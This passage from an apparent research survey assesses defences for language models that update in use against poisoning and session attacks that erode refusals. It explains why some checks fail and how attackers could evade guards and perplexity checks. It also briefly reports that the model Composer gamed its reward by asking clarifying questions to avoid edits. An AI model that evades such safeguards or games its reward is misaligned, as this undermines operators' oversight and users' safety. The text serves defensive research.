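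SESG applies each new disguise to both harmful and harmless requests from Sangfor's own labelled collection, which may protect it further. If attackers always wrote in JSON, the training data would also include harmless JSON requests, so the format would not predict the label. Attackers have more influence through new harmful topics, because the models directly imitate the examples they are given, although the models also write harmless requests on the same topic.

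Human confirmation would do less against the attack on SED, because the injection was real and a reviewer would have rightly confirmed it. The mistake was in the rule SED then drew from it. SESG's harmless counterexamples and pre-release tests address that kind of mistake, but whether a guard is released depends only on its scores on the new threat and earlier ones, so a guard poisoned to block questions about one product could pass.

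The evidence does support a weaker trade-off, in which resisting poisoning makes a system slower. SESG's checks make it much slower than systems that train directly on automatic labels. *Membrane* illustrates the same trade-off. Giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight brought false refusals back to 10.8%, because the guard never retrieved the poisoned entries. At that weight, genuine new entries would probably also have little effect until someone vetted them.

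To measure how much human confirmation helps, researchers would need to give reviewers a mix of genuine and poisoned jailbreaks, count how many poisoned ones the reviewers approve, and retrain the guard on the approved examples. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Ming and colleagues ran such a test.

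## Which protections hold for language models that update in use

A protection for a self-updating language model has to stop published attacks, hold against an adaptive attacker, work on larger models, and have a cost and error rate that an operator can accept on live traffic. No protection has yet passed all four tests. Screening messages before the model trains on them has done best against published session attacks, and keeping each user's updates separate is the most dependable way to protect other users. Model size is the least explored of the four. Attacks have worked on a model with 120 billion parameters, but researchers have tested most of the defences only on models with up to 8 billion.

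### Screening messages before the model trains on them

Feng and colleagues screened the 100 attack sessions they had built for their own chat service. Qwen3Guard, an open guard model with 8 billion parameters, checked each of the first 11 messages separately, and the session ended at the first message it labelled unsafe. The model flagged all 100 sessions before the final request, at message 6.56 on average.

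By that point the service had usually trained on five or six messages. Ending the session deletes the adapter, so those updates do no further harm. They would remain if the operator blocked only the flagged message, or if the updates had gone into a model shared with other users. A service with a shared model could avoid this by waiting until a session ends and training on its text only if the guard has passed all of it.

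The guard reads only the messages, so its output for a given message doesn't depend on the size of the model being updated. However, Feng and colleagues did not report how often Qwen3Guard flags harmless sessions, although they had collected 400 of them for another test. False alarms add up over a session. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, independently each time, it would end 10.5% of harmless sessions within 11 messages (1 − 0.99¹¹). False alarms would matter less if a flag only kept the message out of the training data. The user would still get an answer, so the operator could set a stricter threshold for training on a message than for refusing to answer it.

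Feng and colleagues also did not design their messages to evade a guard. An attacker who tried would face a difficulty, because updates helped the attack only when the model trained on text that was both harmful and on the topic of the final request, which is also the text a guard is most likely to flag. But guards miss many harmful messages in unfamiliar disguises, and it is not known whether training on disguised text weakens refusal as much as training on plain text does.

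### Checking the weights after an update

Antonelli and colleagues proposed a check that measures what an update did to the model, without reading the training text. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions q_i, each with the opening words t_i of a compliant answer. For each pair, it computes how far the update from θ to θ′ lowered the perplexity of those words:

D_i = PPL(t_i | q_i; θ) − PPL(t_i | q_i; θ′)

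It then divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops:

d = mean(D)/sd(D)

The provider flags the update if d is above a threshold chosen for that model. When an update makes a model more willing to start harmful answers in general, most of the 100 perplexities fall and d is large.

The check caught every harmful update in Antonelli and colleagues' test and wrongly flagged at most one of the 50 harmless updates (2%) for each model. With so few harmless updates, the true false-alarm rate could be several times higher. The test covered four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of attack, five training steps on supplied examples. The 100 pairs came from JailbreakBench, which is public, so a provider would have to write new ones to keep the set private. Antonelli and colleagues expect that an attacker could evade the check by guessing the set or by limiting the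 update's effect on a similar public set.

Feng and colleagues then applied the check to their session attack on Qwen3-8B, comparing the blank adapter with the adapter after 11 updates. The check flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, 73 of which had succeeded. They also chose a new threshold using half of the sessions, but it caught no attacks even when they allowed false alarms in up to 10% of harmless sessions.

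The check failed because the damage was largely specific to one request. Suppose an update lowers the perplexity of one reference answer by an amount a and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The average drop is a/100 and the standard deviation is a/10, so d is 0.1 however large a is. If an update lowers all 100 perplexities by an average of 10, with a standard deviation of 5, d is 2. The threshold for Qwen3-8B was 0.77, so the check would miss the first update even if the model no longer resisted that request at all. In Feng and colleagues' test, the reference set covered the same 100 behaviours as the attacks, so gaps in the set did not cause the failure.

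They also tried scoring each of the 11 updates separately and keeping the highest score. At the original threshold, this flagged 80% of attack sessions and 81% of harmless ones. With a threshold set to allow 10% false alarms, it caught 6 of the 50 held-out attacks and flagged 6 of 200 harmless sessions. A check for the largest single drop in perplexity might find narrow damage more often, but only for requests in the reference set, and harmless updates may cause large single drops too.

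### False alarms at the scale of live traffic

Even a false positive rate of 2% is high for a large service. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of which are attacks, and a check catches all 100. It also flags 2% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, or about 20,000, so only about 0.5% of the flagged sessions are attacks.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. An operator would have to run about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%.

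How much this matters depends on what the service does after an alarm. If it discards the adapter and answers with its original weights, 20,000 users lose the benefit of adaptation for one session, which an operator could probably accept. Having staff review 20,000 sessions, or suspending those users, would be much harder to justify.

The perplexity check also takes computation, since the provider runs the model over the reference set before and after each update. If every update starts from the same weights, the provider only needs to do the pre-update run once. A service that checks its adapter after every message would have to process at least 100 reference answers each time.

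### Penalising harmful updates in advance

Another approach changes the update itself. In October 2026, Lee, Patil and colleagues introduced the Lookahead Defense in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*. They designed it for a different threat, in which an attacker tampers with an open model before release so that it behaves safely until someone fine-tunes it on harmless data, which brings out the hidden behaviour.

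The defender first builds a reference set of 50 examples. Each example contains a harmful request, the released model's own response to it (a refusal, for chat models), and a harmless request on the same subject. Let ℓ_i(θ) be the loss of that refusal on the harmful request, and m_i(θ) its loss on the harmless one. A low loss means that the model is likely to refuse. Before each training step, the method previews the update on a copy of the weights:

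θ′ = θ − η·sign(∇L(θ))

Here L is the ordinary training loss and η is the learning rate. Taking the sign moves every weight by the same amount, which roughly matches the step that a common optimiser would take. The method then adds a penalty to the loss:

L + μ·mean[max(0, ℓ_i(θ′) − ℓ_i(θ_0)) + max(0, m_i(θ_0) − m_i(θ′))]

θ_0 stands for the released weights, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is positive if the model would become less likely to refuse the harmful request than it was at release. The second is positive if it would become more likely to refuse the harmless one. Suppose an update would raise the refusal's loss from 0.2 to 0.5 on a harmful request and from 4.0 to 4.3 on its harmless counterpart. The first term is 0.3 and the second is zero, because a refusal of the harmless request has become less likely, as it should.

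The table gives the rate of harmful behaviour in models that attackers had tampered with. For chat models, this is the share of harmful requests they answered, and for agents it is the share of harmful actions, averaged over two benchmarks. The last column gives scores on ordinary tasks, first after normal fine-tuning and then with the defence.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After normal fine-tuning | With Lookahead Defense | Task score |
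|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, chat | 3.0% | 92.5% | 1.0% | 61.6 → 62.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, chat | 0.0% | 61.5% | 1.0% | 72.5 → 74.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, chat | 0.0% | 82.5% | 2.0% | 68.9 → 68.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, agent | 14.0% | 93.9% | 3.5% | 85.9 → 85.5 |
| Granite-4.2-8B, agent | 13.2% | 90.2% | 13.0% | 73.5 → 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, agent that reads screens | 23.3% | 80.3% | 14.2% | 70.0 → 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, agent that reads screens | 8.3% | 64.5% | 0.0% | 67.7 → 67.9 |

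A smaller experiment on an untampered Qwen3-4B is more relevant to self-updating models. Normal fine-tuning on maths problems raised the attack success rate from 0.5% to 9.5%, while the defence kept it at zero. But the defended model refused 9.6% of harmless requests in an over-refusal test, compared with 3.6% after normal fine-tuning. In a tampered model, the protection also lasted through three consecutive fine-tuning tasks with the same reference set, and the attack success rate never exceeded 1.5%.

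Lee and colleagues did not test live updating. Their models trained for 100 to 3,000 steps on harmless datasets, and no attacker chose the data. In a live attack, the attacker writes the training text, and the harm may appear only on a request unlike any of the 50 in the reference set. The penalty has one advantage over the perplexity check, in that a large change on one reference example adds to the penalty in proportion to its size. But if an update changes nothing on the reference examples, the penalty is zero.

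The method would also need relatively more computation in a chat service. Each step previews the update on eight reference examples, with two requests each. Steps that trained on 32 examples took 3.16 seconds each, compared with 2.71 to 2.98 seconds for four other defences. A service that trains on one message at a time would have to process 16 reference texts for every message.

### Carrying over the defences for image classifiers

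Median statistics have no direct equivalent in most language models, which normalise each token separately and so have no shared average for an attacker to distort. The closest counterpart is to combine updates from different users with a rule that limits the effect of outliers, such as taking the median. This cannot help a session adapter, because all its updates come from one user. In a shared model, it can block useful learning. Suppose one user in five asks about farming, and that user's update raises a certain weight by 0.2 while the other four leave it unchanged. The median change is zero, so the farming update to that weight is lost.

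*FedSecurity* (2023) tested such a rule on Pythia-1B, a small language model that seven participants trained together, with one malicious participant in each round. The rule, called m-Krum, kept only the two updates most like the others, and it greatly reduced the damage from a crude attack that raised the model's loss. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that when malicious participants simply trained on harmful examples, the server could hardly distinguish their updates from honest ones. As a remedy, it had the server fine-tune the combined model on safe examples before releasing it.

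Sample filters need a different criterion for text. TLM's filter, which favours unfamiliar text, skipped at most 2% of the messages in Feng and colleagues' attack. A filter that checks the form of the answer, such as the numeric filter for majority voting, works only for a narrow range of tasks.

A filter could instead judge each example by the update it causes. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) compares how far an example moves the weights in a direction associated with harmful answers and in one associated with safe answers. These scores helped identify harmless-looking examples that weaken safety, including across models of different sizes. The work concerns ordinary fine-tuning data, not text written to get a low score. Removing the riskiest examples may not be enough either, since Guo and colleagues found that examples can weaken refusal even when their gradients are unlike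 those of harmful text.

Filters for harmful content miss some of it. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chatbot with 7 billion parameters on conversations of which 30% were offensive. Without a defence, 50.8% of its replies to offensive messages were toxic. Removing the conversations that their best classifier flagged reduced this to 28.2%, still far above the 8.8% for a chatbot trained on clean data. They then replaced the toxic replies in the training conversations with safe ones and trained the model to prefer the safe versions, which reduced the chatbot's rate of toxic replies to 1.2% or less.

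Cheruvu and colleagues tested their method against adaptive attackers, something most of the language-model studies in this section did not do. On a second dataset, with subtler forms of toxicity, an attacker with full access to the classifier reduced the share of toxic examples that the classifier caught by 52 percentage points. The full method still kept toxic replies to 7.9%, compared with 13.1% for a chatbot trained on clean data. An attack on the model that writes the safe replies left 17.3% of replies toxic. The method roughly doubled training time, from 1.22 to 2.49 hours. It is meant to prevent toxic replies. Cheruvu and colleagues say it is not meant to preserve the original model's safety training, so the results do not show that it would protect refusals.

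Averaging the weights over time is already a popular way to steady language-model fine-tuning, but the averaged weights lag behind the current ones (Block and Zhang, 2025, *EMA Without the Lag*). The lag would slow both attacks and useful learning. Suppose a chat service answers with an averaged adapter that keeps 99.9% of its old value at each update, as is common for image classifiers. After 11 equal updates in the same direction, the average has moved only 0.6% as far as the adapter itself. If the average keeps 90% of its old value, it moves 44% as far, whether the updates come from attackers or honest users. Averaging works well against random fluctuations, which an attacker who keeps to one topic doesn't produce. Block and Zhang propose a way to remove the lag, which would also remove the incidental protection it provides.

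Resets are easy to apply to language models, because deleting an adapter restores the original model exactly. However, they come too late against attacks on refusal, because the attacker already has the harmful answer. Resetting more often within a session would stop small updates from building up, but it would also erase most of what the model had learned about the user. It would not stop an attacker who can supply answers as well as questions, because a single gradient step can then be enough. Regular resets are more useful for a shared model, where they limit how long a poisoned update can affect other people.

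### Keeping sessions apart

Giving each session its own adapter prevents one person's messages from changing another person's answers. This protection needs no detector, so it causes no false alarms. It should also work for models of any size and against attackers who know about it, provided the software never applies one user's adapter to another user's request. The main drawback is that the service cannot use what it learns from one user to help the next.

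Isolation does not stop users from weakening refusals in their own sessions, or keep out pasted documents and web pages that other people wrote. An operator could refuse to train on such text, but users often want the model to adapt to specialist documents. Published attacks on language models do not cover this case, so the size of the risk is unknown.

### Updates shared by all users

When users share updates, honest users may not dilute attackers' influence enough to protect the model, even if they outnumber them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this for a service that periodically trains on users' upvotes and downvotes. The attacker writes prompts and votes on the replies, but cannot write the replies or alter anyone else's votes. When 200 of 2,000 training examples were poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter model chose a false claim about an invented subject in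 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5% before.

Honest votes offered little protection. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest examples do not cancel the attack because they mostly push the model in unrelated directions, while the poisoned ones all push it the same way.

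The effect was usually much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. At the smaller data sizes, its statements about invented subjects and financial news stayed normal. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of its answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was an exception. With 200 poisoned examples, the model used the insecure setting the attacker wanted in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it a new fact.

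Cheruvu and colleagues tested a defence in a setting closer to live updating. Their chatbot, built on the small language model BART, retrained periodically on recent conversations. Some of its users were bots that tried to get toxic text past its filters. Without a defence, 54.8% of the chatbot's replies to toxic messages were toxic. An earlier filter reduced this to 18.1%, and the method that replaces toxic replies reduced it to 0.6%. This is encouraging, but BART is much smaller than current chat models and has no comparable safety training that updates could undo.

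*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses a model that learns a series of tasks and checks each new task against earlier ones. It proves that learning still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number. This guarantee does not cover an attacker who keeps poisoning 1% of the tasks, because the number of poisoned tasks then grows in proportion to the total.

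### Safety tests before release, and rollback

An operator who updates a shared model in versions, instead of after every message, can test each version before releasing it, as Cursor does with Composer. Jackson and colleagues describe no tests with malicious users.

Tests like these are good at finding general damage but can miss much narrower poisoning. In Hillel and colleagues' attack on invented subjects, the model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60%, compared with 63% before training. Safety tests can miss narrow damage too. The adapters Feng and colleagues poisoned answered 2.1% of harmful requests from other sessions, compared with 1% for a blank adapter. An operator would have to send each version about 2,000 harmful requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

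Some problems appear only in use. Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because its reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues say they caught this through monitoring, and that the share of replies with edits would otherwise have fallen steeply. They then changed the reward.

An operator who finds a problem can return to an earlier version, but has to know which version is clean. With a release every five hours, a flaw that takes a week to discover could be present in more than 30 versions. Cursor has reported that it takes only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab, its code-suggestion model, and collect the data for the next training step. SESG retrains from the base model, which makes it easier to leave out bad data, but each round takes most of a day.

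The last version that passed its tests may still have been trained on poisoned data. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes poisoned data that reduces a model's ability to learn from later data, including kinds of data it has not yet encountered. In simulations on small image datasets, such attacks also made models forget what they had already learned. The damage is hard to detect by testing the current version, so a later, harmless update may appear to be the cause. The operator can remove the real cause only if it has kept each version's training data as well as its weights, which for a chat service means storing users' messages.
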